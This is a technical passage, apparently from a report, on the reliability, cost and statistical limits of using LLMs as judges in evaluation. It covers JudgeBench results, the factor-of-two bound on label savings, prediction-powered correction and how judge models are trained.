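The lower error rates on AIME are misleading because nearly all the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have misgraded 14% of GPT-4-Turbo's answers and 7% of Claude's, less than the 21% and 10% in the table. In five of the eight rows, a judge that always gave the same verdict could have made fewer errors than GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's grades also reversed the ranking on AMC12, where Claude led by two points but was graded 21 points behind.

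White and colleagues called the study preliminary and said that a more detailed prompt for judging hard maths might change the results. They added that a judge with access to the correct answer would not have this problem. The samples were small, as the percentages are consistent with about 50 zebra puzzles and only 17 SMC questions. Both models are now far behind the leading ones, so these error rates don't describe current judges. But newer judges may still accept wrong answers to questions at the edge of their ability.

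*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found the same pattern. Judges saw two worked solutions to a maths problem and decided whether both, one or neither was correct. Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 74% on the multiple-choice set AQUA-RAT, and 61% on the competition problems of MATH. All eight judges in the main comparison did worst on MATH. The four strongest judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both answers were correct, and had the most trouble when both were wrong.

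### JudgeBench and the age of the answers

The third premise, that the judge is usually older than the model it grades, matters because most tests of judges use answers from outdated models. *JudgeBench*, the best-known example, had GPT-4o answer each question several times, scored the answers with a key, and kept the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time. It then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Since the same model wrote both, a judge gets little help from differences in style, and self-preference cannot favour one model over another.

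Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths and 42 coding. Some answers had failed the automatic check only because of their format, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini mark every answer again and discarded those on which it disagreed with the key. Each judge sees each pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time.

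*JudgeBench* compares the results with a 50% baseline for random guessing. That baseline is right for a judge that guesses once and keeps its choice when the answers are swapped, but a judge that guessed separately each time would pick the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time. A score of 40% can therefore come from a judge that has some skill but often changes its choice when the order changes.

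With the best prompt tested, GPT-4o scored 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 70.6% on its low reasoning setting, 76.6% on medium and 80.9% on high. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96% in the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, but they left out ties, so that figure is not strictly comparable with the others.

The 96% shows that a leading model from 2026 can spot the mistakes of a leading model from 2024. It does not show how well the same judge would grade a model of its own generation. The makers of JudgeBench tested how much the source of the answers matters by building a second set of 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than GPT-4o. All five judges they tried did worse on it:

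| Judge | Pairs from GPT-4o | Pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

Sonnet's score dropped so much partly because the second set contains only questions that Sonnet answered inconsistently. That cannot explain why Llama 3.1 70B lost seven points. The most likely reason is that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to see. GPT-4o was the best judge of Sonnet's pairs, even though it had solved fewer of the original questions than Sonnet. A judge can therefore be weaker than the model it grades and still be the best one available, particularly if it fails on different questions.

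An evaluator can reduce the age gap between the judge and the models it grades by making the newest model the judge as soon as it comes out and regrading the old answers, as Artificial Analysis did in August 2026. But the strongest model has no stronger judge, so the evaluator must either use a weaker one or let the model grade itself, and models often favour their own answers on questions they got wrong. The evaluator can collect some correct labels to adjust the verdicts, but a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of labels needed.

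### How closely solving and judging go together

If checking usually required solving, a model's scores on the two tasks should be similar. *JudgeBench* compared them by having models answer the original questions themselves. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the two overall scores were within two points of each other, but this agreement hides large differences between subjects. The table shows three of the four models:

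| Model | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The models were better at judging maths answers than at solving the problems, but they wrote correct programs more often than they recognised them. There were only 42 coding questions, though all four models showed a gap in the same direction. Bugs may be hard to find by reading, and these judges could not run the code. This weakness matters less in evaluation, because a program can run tests on the code. The scores for judging and solving aren't on the same scale, because a judge chooses between two answers while a solver has to produce one.

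Across eleven judges, Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy at solving problems and its accuracy at judging them: 0.795 on the maths problems of MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU's knowledge questions and 0.899 on the programming tasks of MBPP+. A correlation of 1 would mean that judging accuracy rose in an exact straight line with solving accuracy. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit accounts for 63%, 50% and 81% of the variation in judging accuracy, respectively.

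The study's design probably inflated these figures. Every pair included the judge's own answer, and Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only on pairs with exactly one correct answer. A judge that always chose its own answer would be 90% accurate if that answer was the correct one in 90% of those pairs, and 50% accurate if it was correct in half of them. Better solvers would therefore score higher as judges even if they never read the answers.

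In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having eleven judges mark single answers from three other models. They too found that better solvers tended to be better judges. They then checked whether a judge did better on the individual questions it could solve itself.

A simple comparison would exaggerate the link. On easy questions, the judge usually knows the answer and the other model usually gets it right. Judges also tend to accept answers, so they do well on easy questions whether or not they use what they know. To allow for this, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which measures the link between two things after removing the part that a third accounts for:

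r(solve, judge | answer) = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between solving a question and correctly judging the other model's answer to it, r₂ is the correlation between solving the question and that answer being correct, and r₃ is the correlation between judging the answer correctly and the answer being correct. If r₁ = 0.4, r₂ = 0.4 and r₃ = 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.2 / 0.79, or about 0.25.

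Lin and colleagues concluded that judging ability is largely independent of the ability to answer. They reported 33 partial correlations, one for each judge on each of three datasets. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the largest dataset, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

That conclusion is too strong, because a small correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes can accompany a large difference in error rates. Suppose a judge can solve 70% of the questions, and gives the right verdict on 85% of those and 65% of the rest. Its error rate is more than twice as high on the questions it cannot solve (35% rather than 15%), yet the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly is only about 0.22, before any adjustment for whether the graded answer is correct. Even if the judge were always right on questions it could solve and guessed at random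 on the others, the correlation would be only 0.64.

The two studies' findings are therefore compatible. A model that solves more questions will probably be a better judge overall, but its ability to solve a particular question only weakly predicts whether its verdict on that question is right.

Judges often misgrade answers to questions they can answer correctly themselves. On MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had answered correctly, strong models such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% at judging other models' wrong answers. Averaged over the datasets, the share of answers that each of the eleven judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points too high.

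Lin and colleagues strengthened the link between a judge's ability to solve problems and its ability to grade them by putting the judge's own answer into the prompt as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were then above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, only judges that could solve more than half the questions graded better with this method. A judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one because the two do not match.

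### What weaker judges can still do

Comparing two answers may be easier than marking one, because the judge can focus on where they differ. If two answers to the bookstore question agree on the subtotals of 100, 90 and 90 dollars but give totals of 280 and 295, the judge only has to redo the final sum. This may be why the models in the table judged maths better than they solved it.

The advantage depends on one of the answers being right. In the study by Stephan and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 14B gave the right verdict on 80% of MATH pairs with exactly one correct answer, but on only 51% of all pairs with differing answers, including those where both were wrong. An evaluator without an answer key cannot know which kind of pair it has, and pairs with two wrong answers will be common on very hard questions.

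A judge that makes many mistakes can still rank models correctly if they are far enough apart. Suppose it accepts a share h of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. A model whose true score is p will then get, on average:

judged score = h × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (h − f) × p

The models stay in the same order as long as h is greater than f, but every gap between their scores is multiplied by h − f. In the LiveBench experiment, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 84% of its own correct answers to zebra puzzles and 58% of its own wrong ones, so h − f was 0.26. With such a judge, models with true scores of 80% and 40% would get about 79% and 68%, which are still clearly different. Models with true scores of 80% and 78% would be about half a point apart, and even a benchmark of several thousand questions could not reliably separate them.

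This calculation assumes that the judge treats every model alike. GPT-4-Turbo did not, accepting only 59% of Claude's correct zebra answers. Stephan and colleagues found a more general bias toward the model that was better at the task overall. When exactly one of two answers was correct, judges did well if it came from the better model, with accuracy sometimes close to 100%, but their accuracy was often below 20% if it came from the weaker one.

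Their explanation is that better models write more convincingly and judges respond partly to the writing. Simple features of the text, such as sequences of parts of speech, predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts. Such a judge will usually identify the better of two models, because the better one usually writes more convincingly. It may fail when a new model reasons well but writes plainly.

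The same habit makes weak judges poor at picking the correct answer to a given question. Stephan and colleagues found that using a judge to choose between two models' answers did not reliably improve accuracy. Having the judge model answer the question too and taking the majority of the three answers worked better.

Some results also count directly against requiring a judge to be generally capable. In the same study, Qwen 2.5 14B was a better judge than Qwen 2.5 72B on all three datasets, although the larger model was the best at solving the problems. On *JudgeBench*, a reward model that Skywork trained from Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, about as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and well above the 40.9% of Llama 3.1 8B itself. The comparison slightly favors the reward model because it scores each answer separately, so it cannot lose credit for giving a different verdict when the answers are swapped.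 It also scored 50% on coding, no better than chance, so its advantage came from the other subjects.

### Judging research proposals

General capability is not sufficient either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. These proposals have no answer to look up, and a judge could check them only by carrying out the research, so it has to predict which project would be more worthwhile.

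Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores given with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. Before the discussions and filtering, estimated agreement was 53%, hardly better than chance.

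The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them on about 50%, although both were among the strongest models at other tasks. Almost every model tested scored close enough to 50% that guessing could explain its result.

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to rank the models. Even Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The gap between the models and the human estimate is more certain. Fable 5 came closer to that estimate, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one answered it.

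The labels are expert opinions, not ground truth, so a model that disagreed with them could in principle be right. A commenter on the forum announcement of *TASTE* also objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might improve the models' scores, but it might also change which proposals the experts prefer.

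## Cost, speed and how many labels a judge can save

Expert readers, such as those who scored the *TASTE* proposals, are slow and expensive. The usual reason for replacing them with an LLM judge is to save money, since a judge's verdicts cost far less than people's. But where an answer key already exists, a program can grade answers for almost nothing.

### Making a key and using it

Grading has a fixed cost and a cost that grows with the number of answers:

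total cost = K + c × M × Q

Here K is the cost of making and maintaining the answer key, c is the cost of grading one answer, M is the number of models and Q is the number of questions. With string matching, K can be large but c is close to zero. With a judge that works without a key, K is zero and c is the price of one verdict.

For many LiveBench tasks, a program produced the answer key along with the questions, so the main cost was writing the program. When a person has to work out each answer, the cost of the key grows with the number of questions. If each answer takes $10 worth of an expert's time, a key for 500 questions costs $5,000. That comes to 50 cents per graded answer if the evaluator tests 20 models, or 1 cent if the evaluator tests 1,000. Replacing a sixth of the questions, as LiveBench did at each update, would add about $830 each time.

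At these prices, a judge costing 1.5 cents per answer would be cheaper than the handmade key until the evaluator had tested 667 models. The key's cost per model falls with reuse because one correct answer can be used to grade every model, whereas a person's verdict on a travel guide applies only to that guide.

The checking program also needs upkeep. Grynets and colleagues found several faults in their own system for testing converted database code. A single network outage had caused it to record 109 conversions as failures, and another fault accounted for about 32 of the 41 conversions it had marked as blocked. They estimate that the repeats and control runs they consider necessary make an evaluation two to three times as expensive.

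### The price of 190,000 verdicts

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare 20 models on 500 questions, running the judge on each pair of answers in both orders. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 190 × 500 × 2 = 190,000 verdicts. Comparing each model with one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval 2 does, takes 20 × 500 × 2 = 20,000. Adding a 21st model would take another 20,000 verdicts if every pair is compared, or 1,000 with a fixed opponent.

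Soumik gives a price of about $0.001 per evaluation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both prices are for the combined strategy, which calls the judge twice for each pair and swaps the answers between calls. One evaluation therefore appears to cover both orders, and the number of evaluations is half the number of verdicts:

| Design | Verdicts | Evaluations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
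|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of models | 190,000 | 95,000 | $95 | $1,425 |
| One fixed opponent | 20,000 | 10,000 | $10 | $150 |

If the prices covered only one call, the costs would double. The prices are also from 2025 and for judging short chatbot answers, and judging long reports or records of an agent's work will cost more.

Under the combined strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human votes slightly more often than Claude did, although Claude is more expensive. On LLMBar, having the judge reason first in a single call was more accurate than the two-call combined strategy for all five judges. Claude's accuracy fell from 87% with one call to 78% with two, partly because order swapping lowers accuracy on this test set.

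An evaluator with several judges can also choose which judge to use on which answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*. The evaluator knows each judge's price but not how much its scores vary on each answer, and must divide a fixed budget so that the final scores are as accurate as possible.

### Judges compared with people and programs

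In their study of self-preference, Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two judge models score 2,000 answers, or about 4 cents per answer for both judges together. They estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, or $2.50 to $3.75 per answer, which is 64 to 96 times as much.

The $77.81 covers only the scoring. To check the judges, Yang and colleagues also had three experts sort 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. On a sample chosen to be difficult, the experts and the judges agreed in 79.8% of pairs on whether the two answers were equally good. Evaluators will usually need some human work of this kind to know whether they can trust a judge.

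The next table shows the estimated time and cost of grading 10,000 answers (20 models on 500 questions). The estimates assume that a test run takes one minute on a machine rented for 6 cents an hour, a judge takes 5 seconds per call, and a person takes 5 minutes per answer. The judge compares each answer with a fixed opponent's answer in both orders and handles ten calls at a time, the limit in Soumik's experiments. The cost of human grading is based on the estimate by Yang and colleagues.

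| Grader | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| String match against an existing key | Almost nothing | Under a second |
| Test run | $10 | 167 machine-hours, or 1 hour 40 minutes on 100 machines |
| LLM judge | $10 to $150 | About 3 hours |
| Human rater | $25,000 to $37,500 | 833 working hours |

Running tests can cost as much as using a cheap judge, and tests for large software projects can take much longer than a minute. The main reason to prefer tests over judges is therefore accuracy. String matching is much faster and cheaper than the alternatives, but it only works when the answer is a number, a letter or a short phrase.

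A judge can cost more than the work it grades. In one experiment by Grynets and colleagues, a model converted 1,802 files for about $1.20, and the judge calls to check them cost about $3. Both sums are small, but a budget that covered only the conversion would have left out about three quarters of the total.

Grynets and colleagues also calculate the cost of showing that an answer is correct. A full run on their 216 pieces of converted code cost $3 to $4, or 3 to 4 cents for each of the 108 shown to be correct. They rank the result of running the code highest, followed by human annotation, simple checks of the text and, last, a judge's verdict. A lower-ranked verdict never overrides a higher-ranked one on the same question, however many lower-ranked verdicts the evaluator can afford.

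### What an agreement rate leaves open

Since human labels cost dollars and judge verdicts cost cents, evaluators would like to buy a few labels and use them to correct a large number of verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. They consider grades with only two values. The true grade s is 1 if an answer is good and 0 if it is bad, and the judge's verdict s̃ is also 1 or 0. Three probabilities then describe how a judge grades a model:

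- b is the model's true score, the probability that its answer is good.
- p is the probability that the judge passes a good answer.
- q is the probability that the judge fails a bad answer.

The agreement rate and the judge bias follow from these:

agreement = b × p + (1 − b) × q

judge bias = (1 − q) × (1 − b) − (1 − p) × b

The first product in the bias formula is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly passes, and the second is the share that it wrongly fails. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the bias, but both lower the agreement rate. At an agreement rate of 85%, the two shares add up to 15%, so the judge's score for the model can be anywhere from 15 points too low, if all the errors are wrong failures, to 15 points too high, if all are wrong passes.

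Two judges with the same agreement rate, 85%, can score the same model 30 points apart. Suppose the model's true score is 70%. A judge that passes every good answer and half the bad ones (p = 1, q = 0.5) gives it 85%. A judge that fails every bad answer and 15 of every 70 good ones (p ≈ 0.79, q = 1) gives it 55%.

A bias that is the same for every model would not affect their ranking, but a judge may be too lenient with one model and too strict with another. If agreement is 85% for both models, the ranking is guaranteed to be right only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by only about two points, so guaranteeing their order would take about 99% agreement for each model. These are worst cases, and most judges will do better.

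Some judges, however, rank models in completely the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself and passes a model on each question where their answers match. The judge gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, for a true score of 85, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more, for a true score of 95.

On the 80 questions the judge gets right, both models agree with it and pass. On the other 20, a model passes only if it makes the same mistake as the judge. Model A is wrong on 15 of these, so its judged score is 80 + 15 = 95. Model B is wrong on 5, so its judged score is 85. A perfect model would score 80. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses when the questions have two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is right.

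Real models do not fit this pattern exactly, and most judges do more than compare an answer with their own. But when Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on MMLU using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key, the ranking changed considerably, even though 79% of Llama's answers were correct.

A less accurate judge can produce a better ranking if its errors are random. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. With four options, this judge marks as correct 60% of a model's correct answers and about 13% of its wrong ones, whichever model it is grading. Models with true scores of 90% and 80% would get about 55% and 51%, and the simulation preserved the ranking almost perfectly. A judge's errors can distort a ranking when they depend on the model being graded, which the agreement rate does not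 measure.

### Correcting verdicts with a few true labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average verdict without requiring any knowledge of why the judge makes mistakes. The evaluator obtains verdicts on a large number of answers, N, and both verdicts and true labels on a smaller number, n. The estimate of the model's true score is then:

estimate = (average of s̃ over the N answers) + (average of s − s̃ over the n labelled answers)

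The second term measures the judge's bias on the labelled answers and removes it from the average verdict. Suppose the judge passes 87.8% of a large set of answers. Of 1,000 labelled answers, 901 are good, but the judge passes only 880 of the 1,000. The correction adds the difference, 2.1 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 89.9%. If the labelled answers are a random sample, the estimate is right on average whatever mistakes the judge makes.

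The corrected estimate can still be less precise than the labels alone. Suppose the model's true score is 90% and the judge passes 92% of good answers and fails half the bad ones, so b = 0.9, p = 0.92 and q = 0.5. With 1,000 labels alone, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. With the same 1,000 labels, the correction and unlimited judge verdicts, it is 1.10 points. The judge disagrees with the true label on 12.2% of answers, while only 10% of answers are bad, so the judge's bias is harder to measure than the model's score.

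The remedy is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the score from the labels alone. With the best weight, adding the judge never makes the result less precise. In this example, the corrected estimate gets a weight of about 0.35 and the standard error falls to 0.88 points.

The correlation ρ between the true grades and the verdicts determines how much this helps. With an unlimited number of verdicts, using the judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of true labels by:

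gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The squared correlation can be calculated from the three probabilities. If v = b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − q) is the score that the judge gives the model, then:

ρ² = b / (1 − b) × (p − v)² / (v × (1 − v))

In the example, v is 0.878 and ρ² is 9 × 0.042² / (0.878 × 0.122), or about 0.15. The gain is about 1.17, so a judge with 88% agreement makes 1,000 true labels worth at most about 1,170, a saving of only 170. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data if it treats the judge as a black box and labels answers chosen at random.

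Even this small gain can be worth paying for. With 10,000 extra verdicts, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,156 labels. The additional 156 would cost $390 at $2.50 each. Judging all 11,000 answers would cost $11 to $165 at Soumik's prices, although the model being evaluated would also have to produce 10,000 more answers. The evaluator still has to pay for the first 1,000 labels.

### The factor-of-two limit

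The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues covers a judge that is no better at judging than the model is at its task. If the agreement rate is at least one half but no higher than the model's true score, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The gain is then at most 2, so however many verdicts the evaluator collects from the judge, they help no more than doubling the number of true labels would.

To see why, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge agrees with the true label on 900 of the 1,000. The most useful judge with that agreement rate catches all 100 bad answers, so its 100 errors are all good answers that it wrongly fails. It fails 200 answers in total, so an answer it fails has only a 50% chance of being bad. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the gain is 1.8. The gain approaches 2 as the model's score and the agreement rate both approach 100%.

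The limit is only an upper bound, and a judge with high agreement can still save no labels. Suppose a judge ignores the answers and passes 90% of them at random. If the model's true score is also 90%, the judge agrees with the true label 82% of the time and has no bias. But its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good, so the gain is exactly 1. The evaluator cannot rely on the lack of bias either, because confirming it takes as many labels as measuring the model's score directly.

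Dorner and colleagues suggest reporting balanced agreement, (p + q) / 2, which is harder to inflate when most answers are good. The random judge has a balanced agreement of 50%, which shows that it is useless. The judge in the earlier example has a balanced agreement of 71%, well below its 88% agreement.

The limit is stricter for yes-or-no questions when the judge marks a model's answers by comparing them with the judge's own answers, and the model is right wherever the judge is. Using the judge then multiplies the value of the labels by at most 1.125, so 1,000 labels with the judge are worth no more than 1,125 without it. The judge also reverses the ranking in this situation.

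The theorem also applies to crowd workers when their majority verdict is less accurate than the model they grade. This could become more common as models improve.

### How the limit compares with real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain on three benchmarks. For MMLU, they took most of the models' answers from a public leaderboard and again treated the judge's own answer as the answer key. The gain was below 2, often far below, in every case except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B.

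On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's verdicts with the majority votes of human experts, leaving out ties. For some of the six models the gain came close to 2, but it never reached 2. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the gain stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest.

The MMLU and TruthfulQA results come from treating the judge's answers as the answer key. This is a crude way to use a judge, so the results may understate what a good prompt could achieve. The MT-Bench result is closer to normal practice, but GPT-4, the judge, and the models it graded date from 2023. The theorem does not depend on these choices. A newer judge can exceed the theorem's limit only if it judges better than the new model performs its task.

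A judge can provide more information if it gives a probability instead of a plain pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using the probability it assigned to the evaluated model's answer. This improved the gain for every model. The gain slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B but remained below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

A judge that is weaker overall may still be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked the 57 subjects of MMLU separately. The gain was below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B. When those models judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded 2 in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama.

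Dorner and colleagues name three situations in which a judge can save more than half the labels. Checking an answer may be much easier than producing it, as with some mathematical problems. Developers may have enough data to train a specialised evaluator that outperforms the model at this task. Or the model under test may be weak, which is common because many applications use small models to save money. The maximum factor by which a judge can reduce the number of labels needed rises in proportion to its advantage over the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, that factor can be as high as 4.

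Very hard benchmarks can also fall outside the theorem, because even the best models score low on them. Suppose a model scores 40%, and a judge correctly grades 90% of its good answers and 90% of its bad ones. The judge's agreement rate of 90% is well above the model's score, and 1,000 labels are worth up to 2,700 without the judge. Such a judge is hard to find, because judges tend to make more errors on problems they cannot solve.

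### Assuming limits on a judge's errors

The theorem covers methods that learn about the judge only from the labels for the model under test. An evaluator who already knew the judge's error rates could do much better. Continuing the example, suppose the evaluator knows that the judge wrongly fails 8% of good answers and catches 50% of bad ones. If x is the share of answers that are bad, the judge will fail this share of all answers:

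share failed = 0.08 × (1 − x) + 0.50 × x = 0.08 + 0.42 × x

If the judge fails 12.2% of a very large set of answers, x must be 10%, and the evaluator needs no labels for this model.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much knowing the judge's error rates helps an evaluator who also has some labels. If the evaluator knows the error rates exactly, n labels and N further verdicts are equivalent to n × (1 + (N/n) × ρ²) labels. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 verdicts and a ρ² of 0.148, that is about 2,480 labels, compared with 1,156 when the error rates are unknown. This number keeps growing as the evaluator adds verdicts, so the factor-of-two limit no longer applies.

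In practice, nobody knows the error rates exactly. Shen and colleagues use constrained maximum likelihood, which assumes only that each rate lies within certain limits. They first compare the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels and calculate a range for each error rate that should contain the true value with 75% probability. If the judge caught 5 of 10 bad answers, the range for that rate would be roughly 34% to 66%. They then choose the failure rate, and the error rates within these ranges, that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. The ranges become narrower as the number of labels grows.

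On a dataset of safe and unsafe replies, with Llama 3.3 70B judging the small model Alpaca 7B, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately increased the reduction to more than 30% when labels were scarce. On a dataset of toxic comments, the reductions were up to about 9% without grouping and 23% with it.

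Squared error normally falls in proportion to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more. These gains are useful but far smaller than exact knowledge of the judge would allow. The method sets its limits from the same human labels that it uses for the estimate, so it has no outside information about the judge. The models under test were also small and weak, so it is unclear how well the method works on leading models.

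Collecting more verdicts cannot remove the error caused by incorrect limits. If the evaluator in the example assumed that the judge wrongly fails 10% of good answers, when the true figure is 8%, the estimated share of bad answers would fall from 10% to 5.5%. A two-point error in the share of bad answers that the judge catches would change the estimate by only about half a point. Shen and colleagues show that this happens generally when failures are rare, because nearly all the answers are then good, and a small error in the rate at which the judge fails good answers affects many of them.

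Evaluators can also measure a judge's errors on models that people have already graded and use the results to correct its scores for a new model. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that five human-labelled datasets were enough to reduce the largest error in the estimated scores to 1.2%. That was about half the error of the best panel of 14 models.

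This approach works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new model as on the earlier ones. GPT-4-Turbo's errors differed between models in the LiveBench experiment, where it accepted 84% of its own correct answers to zebra puzzles but only 59% of Claude's. An evaluator who measured GPT-4-Turbo's error rates on its own answers and used them to correct Claude's judged score of 52% would get (0.52 − 0.58) / 0.26, or about −23%. The sample was small and the judge was poor, but a negative score is at least obviously wrong. With a better judge, the same mistake could produce a plausible score that was several points off.

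## Why judge models are hard to train

An evaluator can use true labels to correct a judge's scores, and a developer can use them to train a better judge. Training can work well. On *JudgeBench*, a small trained reward model did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But training takes far more labels than correcting scores does, and the judge can learn the labels' mistakes.

### How developers train a judge

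*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to train a judge model. A developer collects questions and has several models answer them. Each answer or pair of answers gets a label, the verdict the judge should learn to give. The developer writes a prompt that sets the judge's task, such as picking the better of two answers, and trains a general-purpose model on the prompts and labels. Finally, the developer tests the judge on labelled answers it has not seen, ideally from models that contributed nothing to the training data.

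Judge models are commonly trained in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model complete judgements, usually an explanation and a verdict, and makes those words more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two judgements of the same answers, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one, and makes the first more probable relative to the second. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own judgements and a program rewards those whose verdict matches the label.

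A developer can make a training pair from the bookstore question by having a model answer it several times and using a program to compare each final answer with the key, 280. The developer pairs a reply that ends in 280 with one that ends in 295 and labels the first as better. Because one model wrote both replies, the judge cannot use differences in style between models. The developer also adds the same pair in the opposite order, with the label reversed. The judge's input includes the question and the two replies, but not the key or the label.

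Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges at Meta on pairs of this kind with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the judge wrote five judgements, and each earned a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The training algorithm compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

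Suppose three of the five judgements correctly pick 280 and two pick 295. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the correct judgements get an advantage of +0.82 and the wrong ones −1.22. The algorithm then makes the words in the correct judgements more probable and the words in the wrong ones less probable. The judge learns only from pairs with a mix of right and wrong judgements, because if all five are right or all five are wrong, every reward equals the average.

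The method also works for single answers. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), the judge reads one solution and predicts 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and a program rewards the judge if its prediction matches a hidden label from the answer key.

### Where the labels come from

A judge's training labels can come from people, a stronger model or an answer key. Of the four early judges that Huang and colleagues studied, Auto-J used human labels, PandaLM used verdicts from GPT-3.5, and JudgeLM and Prometheus used verdicts from GPT-4.

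People can label almost any task, but 100,000 labels would cost $250,000 to $375,000 at Yang and colleagues' estimate of $2.50 to $3.75 per answer. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) paid about $4,000, or 4 cents each, for 100,000 GPT-4 judgements in *JudgeLM*.

An answer key can also supply cheap labels, but it yields useful pairs only for questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. In one set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, 36% to 65% met this condition, depending on the model. A key also usually covers only the final answer, so it labels a solution as correct even if two mistakes in it cancel out.

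| Source | Cost of 100,000 labels | Main errors | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $250,000 to $375,000 | Personal taste, persuasive but wrong answers | Any task the labellers understand |
| A stronger model | About $4,000 in 2023 | The model's own biases and mistakes | Any task, but less reliably on hard ones |
| An answer key | Little beyond the cost of generating answers | Faulty keys, correct answers reached by bad reasoning | Only verifiable tasks |

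### JudgeLM

JudgeLM was an early test of how well a judge model could be trained on cheap labels. Zhu and colleagues collected 105,000 questions, took answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score random pairs of answers and explain its scores. They used 100,000 of the questions to train three sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot. The training was necessary, since without it the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the test questions.

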